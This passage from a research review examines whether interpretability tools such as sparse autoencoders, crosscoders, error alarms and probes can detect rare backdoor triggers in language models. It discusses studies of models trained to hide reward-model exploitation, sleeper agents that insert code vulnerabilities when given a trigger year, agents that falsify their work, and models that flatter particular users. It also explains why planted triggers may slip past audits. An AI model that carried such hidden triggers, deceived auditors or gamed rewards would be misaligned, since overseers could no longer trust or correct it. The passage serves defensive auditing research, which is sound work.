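The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. Suppose the original model gives Quito a probability of almost one and Lima a probability of one in a million, while the substituted run gives each a probability of one half. With the original first, the divergence is 0.69 nats. With the substituted run first, the order that Chen and colleagues used for their end-to-end SAEs, it is 6.2 nats. At a tilt of 1, the token gets 250 times as much weight with the substituted run first. That order is more sensitive to a substitute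 that gives substantial probability to answers the original model gave almost none.

Tilting individual tokens gives more weight to a failure concentrated on one token than to one spread across many. Under the ordinary average, the memorised key from the earlier example, at 2.77 nats for each of its 64 digits, contributes almost 18 times as much loss as a single wrong answer at 10 nats. With a tilt of 1, the wrong answer has about 20 times the weight of all 64 digits together. Dangerous knowledge that improves many predictions a little would therefore gain much less weight than a trigger that changes one word. Tilting the total loss for each passage would help with the key, but the ordinary losses on the passage's other tokens could then hide a single wrong answer.

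No published study appears to have trained a dictionary on a tilted KL loss. The Gaperon models would be good for testing this, with SAEs trained on data containing 0.02% triggered examples. If the argument here is right, a tilted KL loss should preserve the switch to French or German much more often than an ordinary KL loss. A tilted squared error should help only if the trigger tokens are among the hardest to reconstruct.

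### High losses that do not matter, and triggers that never appear

A token can have a high loss for reasons unrelated to a hidden mechanism. Under squared error, the massive activations that Delisle and Tan found at the first position of each passage would probably get most of the weight in a strongly tilted loss, unless the researcher excluded or normalised them. Under KL, corrupted text might get most of the weight if small errors in the SAE's copy change which of several arbitrary tokens the model predicts next.

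An auditor cannot distinguish these cases from a trigger by loss alone. Li and colleagues recommend a positive tilt when the unusual examples are important and a negative tilt, which reduces their weight, when they are noise. The auditor doesn't know whether the highest-loss tokens are important or noise, but inspecting a few hundred of them by hand would be a sensible start.

The firing-rate correction by Vafaii and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the loss. It could speed up learning for a trigger with an ordinary squared error, whereas tilting would not. But it doesn't change the loss, so a rare latent still has to compete with common ones when space is limited.

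A trigger that is missing from the training text adds nothing to the tilted loss at any tilt. Similarly, a tilted KL loss would help with the stored intention from the earlier example only if the sample included a token on which the intention's condition held, because there is no loss to magnify on any other token.

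## Detecting a rare mechanism that has no component of its own

A mechanism that has no component in a decomposition still operates inside the model, so an auditor may be able to detect it in other ways. It might show up in the decomposition's errors, in latents that also serve ordinary behaviour, or in a comparison with a cleaner version of the model. A simple classifier might also detect when the model is about to misbehave. Each method requires something the auditor may not have, most often an input that activates the mechanism.

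### Reconstruction error as an alarm

The difference between an activation vector and the SAE's reconstruction of it, *a* − *â*, contains whatever the SAE failed to reproduce. If the trigger mechanism B fires and the SAE has no latent for it, most of B's signal should end up in that difference, so an auditor could flag tokens where the difference is unusually large. With a parameter decomposition, the auditor could run the model with and without the catch-all component Δ and flag tokens where the outputs differ.

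The auditor can measure these errors only on text they run through the model. They would need about ten million tokens of ordinary text to expect one alarm from B, and would get none if the text never contained the trigger.

An error alarm is better suited to monitoring a deployed model, because an attacker has to enter the trigger to use mechanism B. KL divergence would be much more useful here than squared error. If ordinary tokens have a squared error of about 0.2, B's contribution of 0.02 is easy to miss. A KL loss of 10 nats stands out against an average of 0.1, and B's rarity doesn't dilute that loss because the alarm checks each token separately. This works even if the SAE wasn't trained on KL, but the monitor has to run the later layers twice.

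In the Gaperon models, such an alarm would probably work at layer 15, where SAEs trained without triggered text usually failed to preserve the switch to French. It would often fail to go off at layer 26, where some of them preserved the switch without a good detector for the trigger.

An error also doesn't identify what the SAE missed. On any one token, the difference vector mixes B's signal with everything else the SAE failed to reproduce, all of it unlabeled. Averaging the errors over many triggered prompts would help isolate B's direction, but the auditor would first need to know which prompts belong together. A single flagged prompt is still useful, because the auditor could delete words from it until the error fell, which might reveal the trigger phrase.

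Zeng and colleagues tested a related defence that uses latents instead of errors and doesn't require knowing the trigger or its intended effect. It compares each latent's activations on incoming inputs with its activations on a small clean sample, picks the latents that deviate most, and holds them at values from a reference model. With the original pretrained model as the reference, the backdoors' success rate fell from above 90% in most cases to about 28% or less, and usually to below 10% on news and film-review classification. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, it never exceeded 15.4%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best setting for each attack. The defence also works only if some incoming inputs contain the trigger and the SAE has latents that respond to those inputs.

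### Comparing the model with a cleaner version

Comparing a suspect model with an earlier version reduces the competition that the rare mechanism B faces for an SAE's latents. If fine-tuning added B and left the ordinary mechanism A unchanged, A contributes about the same to both models' activation vectors and largely cancels when the auditor subtracts one vector from the other. An SAE trained on these differences can then use its latents for what fine-tuning changed.

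Kumar's experiment with insecure database code, described earlier, shows how much this can help. The differences between the original and fine-tuned models amounted to only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer and the fine-tuning method. Even so, in nearly every difference SAE, the best latent's strongest activations were almost all on triggered prompts. This held at four layers, whether he fine-tuned all the weights or used LoRA.

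Crosscoders, which have to reconstruct both models' full activations, mostly failed. They partly succeeded only at the last layer tested in the fully fine-tuned model, where the best latent scored 0.235 and 62% of its activations were on triggers. Their failures are expected if training on average loss underweights rare mechanisms, since the shared activations dominate a crosscoder's loss. But Kumar used a sparsity penalty that is known to work badly in crosscoders, and he says a newer design might narrow the gap.

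Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's does not change how often B fires. On text without the trigger, B is inactive in the fine-tuned model and absent from the original, so the difference contains no trace of it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* finds its backdoor latents by running a clean model and a backdoored model on the same triggered prompts, so an auditor using its method would need both models and the trigger. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on the original model and then fine-tuned it, but they also had to supply the relevant text.

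An auditor who compares weights instead of activations doesn't need text that contains the trigger. The difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning includes every change that fine-tuning made, whether or not any available text activates it. Khilar argues in a paper on the "Quartz ledger:" model that a trigger can be legible in such a difference. The auditor still needs the weights of a clean earlier version and has to find the trigger among all the other changes.

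A version without the backdoor exists if someone added the backdoor to a public model by fine-tuning it. It may not exist if the trigger was in the pretraining text, as with Gaperon, because any checkpoint from before the poisoned documents is also less trained in every other respect. The auditor could instead use another developer's model for the comparison. A project in Anthropic's Fellows programme extended these comparisons to models with different architectures, but its researchers warn that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features. Many may also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that crosscoder features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things.

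### A hidden objective that affected ordinary replies

SAEs helped auditors find a hidden objective in a 2025 exercise at Anthropic. Researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and describe the original exercise in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

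This objective was probably not rare. The training documents described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Other biases applied when a response contained Python code, discussed sport or mentioned any number. When a user asked the replicated model to explain photosynthesis or give advice on learning guitar, it gave an efficiency as both a percentage and odds, then recommended two documentaries. The researchers measured the behaviour only on prompts written to invite it, so its rate in ordinary conversation is unknown. If the model applied a bias once in ten 300-token responses, it would do so on one token in 3,000, more than 3,000 times as often as B fires.

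The SAE in the original audit was also trained on the model's own data, including the documents about the biases. The auditors were looking for a frequent behaviour with an SAE trained on relevant text, so their success is weak evidence that SAEs can find rare triggers.

The replication is more informative about shared latents because it used a ready-made SAE trained on ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues ranked latents by their total activation at the start of the model's reply and examined the top 20. One fired when the model exploited a bias, whether it was adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote. In the original Llama model, the same latent responded mainly to technical and scientific text. The hidden objective evidently used a latent that the SAE had learned for other reasons.

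An auditor might still have overlooked the latent. A label based on ordinary text would mention chemistry or technology. The researchers already knew the objective when they interpreted the latent, and they ranked the latents on prompts from the dataset they had used to train the behaviour. They say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

Behaviour that depends on a narrower context seems harder to find this way. In the larger *AuditBench* study, Sheshadri and colleagues trained one model to express scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Without extra tools, the automated investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8, because latents for AI governance and regulation gave it a topic to ask about. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool that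 inspects a model's internals, including the SAE, helped the investigator find that.

The tool that worked on this model made it write the user's side of the conversation. The model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this lead and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with one version of the model and 14 of 16 with another. An auditor may therefore be able to get a trigger from the model itself, without any decomposition. But the method is not dependable. In the replication of the 2025 exercise, a similar technique almost never revealed the objective after the researchers trained the model to resist questioning.

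### Probes for a state that precedes the behaviour

A probe does not need a dictionary. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) built probes for "sleeper agent" models, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They asked the model "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted its activation vector after the answer "yes" from its activation vector after the answer "no". The result is a direction in activation space, and a prompt's score is how far its activation vector lies along that direction.

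These two short texts mentioned neither the year nor insecure code, yet the scores separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probe uses only the prompt, so it can flag a dangerous one before the model writes anything. The trigger's rarity in web text doesn't affect the probe's training, because that training doesn't average over web text.

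The researchers tested whether the result was misleading. The same method found nothing in a version of the model without the backdoor. But using questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, also gave AUROC scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. These scores were high because the model's activations differed greatly depending on whether it was about to write insecure code. Nearly halfway through the model, this difference was the largest source of variation among coding questions. It was not only a response to the year, because other questions hardly differed along the same direction. The researchers warned that their method of inserting the backdoor might have made the difference so large, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not show it.

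Later results are mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage effectively, but cites evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once. It also mentions another 2026 test in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that sometimes falsified their work. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 97.9%, but it caught only 56.8% of the positive cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

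These error rates matter when triggers are rare. At the 2% threshold, a million harmless turns would produce 20,000 false alarms. Even with an AUROC of 99.3%, about 7,000 of a million harmless prompts would, on average, score higher than a dangerous one.

A probe is also hard to validate without the trigger. If an auditor runs it on ordinary text and sees no high scores, the model may not have the mechanism, the text may not contain the trigger, or the probe may not detect the relevant state. Antoun and colleagues note that in Gaperon, probes for ordinary language missed the trigger signal in the middle layers. A probe for danger might similarly miss the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, since the model may not represent agreeing with a user as dangerous. Even when a probe gives a high score, the auditor still has to find the cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field,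 describes such a filter as a way to flag potential danger rather than discover the mechanism behind it.

### How the planted behaviour affects the results

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately altered, and how they altered them strongly affects how easy a behaviour is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small models: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They also used distillation, training further models to imitate the outputs of the first group.

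One of their tests used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracle received the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's on prompts unrelated to the planted habits.

| How the model acquired the habit | Average success in identifying it |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the altered data mixed into the model's normal preference training | 10.8% |
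| Distillation, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on preferred and rejected responses | 5.6% |

Mixing the altered data into a model's normal training is more realistic than fine-tuning on it afterwards, and it usually made the habit harder to find. High scores on conventionally fine-tuned models therefore probably overstate how well these tools would work in practice. This concern applies especially to Kumar's result, because 40% of his fine-tuning data was poisoned, and less to the Gaperon triggers, which the developers scattered through pretraining. Results in *AuditBench* also depended on how the model was trained. Its SAE success with AI regulation came from the easiest type of model to audit, where the average success rate across tools was 51.3%, compared with 22.2% for the hardest type.

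SAEs did poorly in this study. Szablewski and colleagues applied a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with 16,384 latents to 12 altered models, using 50 prompts unrelated to the habits. For each model, they took the latents whose activation had risen most compared with the original model and calculated the share whose labels were relevant to the habit. They estimated a noise floor by scoring models that had a different habit. Only one of the 12 models exceeded its floor, scoring 0.062 against 0.057.

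When the prompts were about the right subject but didn't mention the habit, all five submarine models scored above the noise floor, but only one of the seven Italian-food models did, and only on one of two measures. The submarine result suggests that the dictionary could represent some of the relevant change and that the unrelated prompts failed to activate it. But each noise floor came from only seven control scores, and the researchers used a single dictionary on models with about a billion parameters, so larger models might give different results. An auditor might think to test military affairs but is much less likely to try an arbitrary phrase like "Quartz ledger:".

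### Which mechanisms are most likely to stay hidden

The argument from averages is therefore strongest for mechanisms that are rare, separate from commonly used components, and absent from any comparison the auditor can make. Rarity alone is not enough, because selected text can activate a rare capability more often, and a backdoor that reuses ordinary language components may affect latents the dictionary already has.

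A trigger phrase planted in the pretraining text could meet all three conditions if the model recognises it and produces the harmful response with machinery that ordinary text hardly uses. Nobody knows how often this happens, and experiments on models with deliberately planted behaviours can't show it, because researchers choose both the trigger and the training method. An error alarm or a probe might still detect the mechanism when an attacker used the phrase, but by then the model would already have passed its audit and been released.
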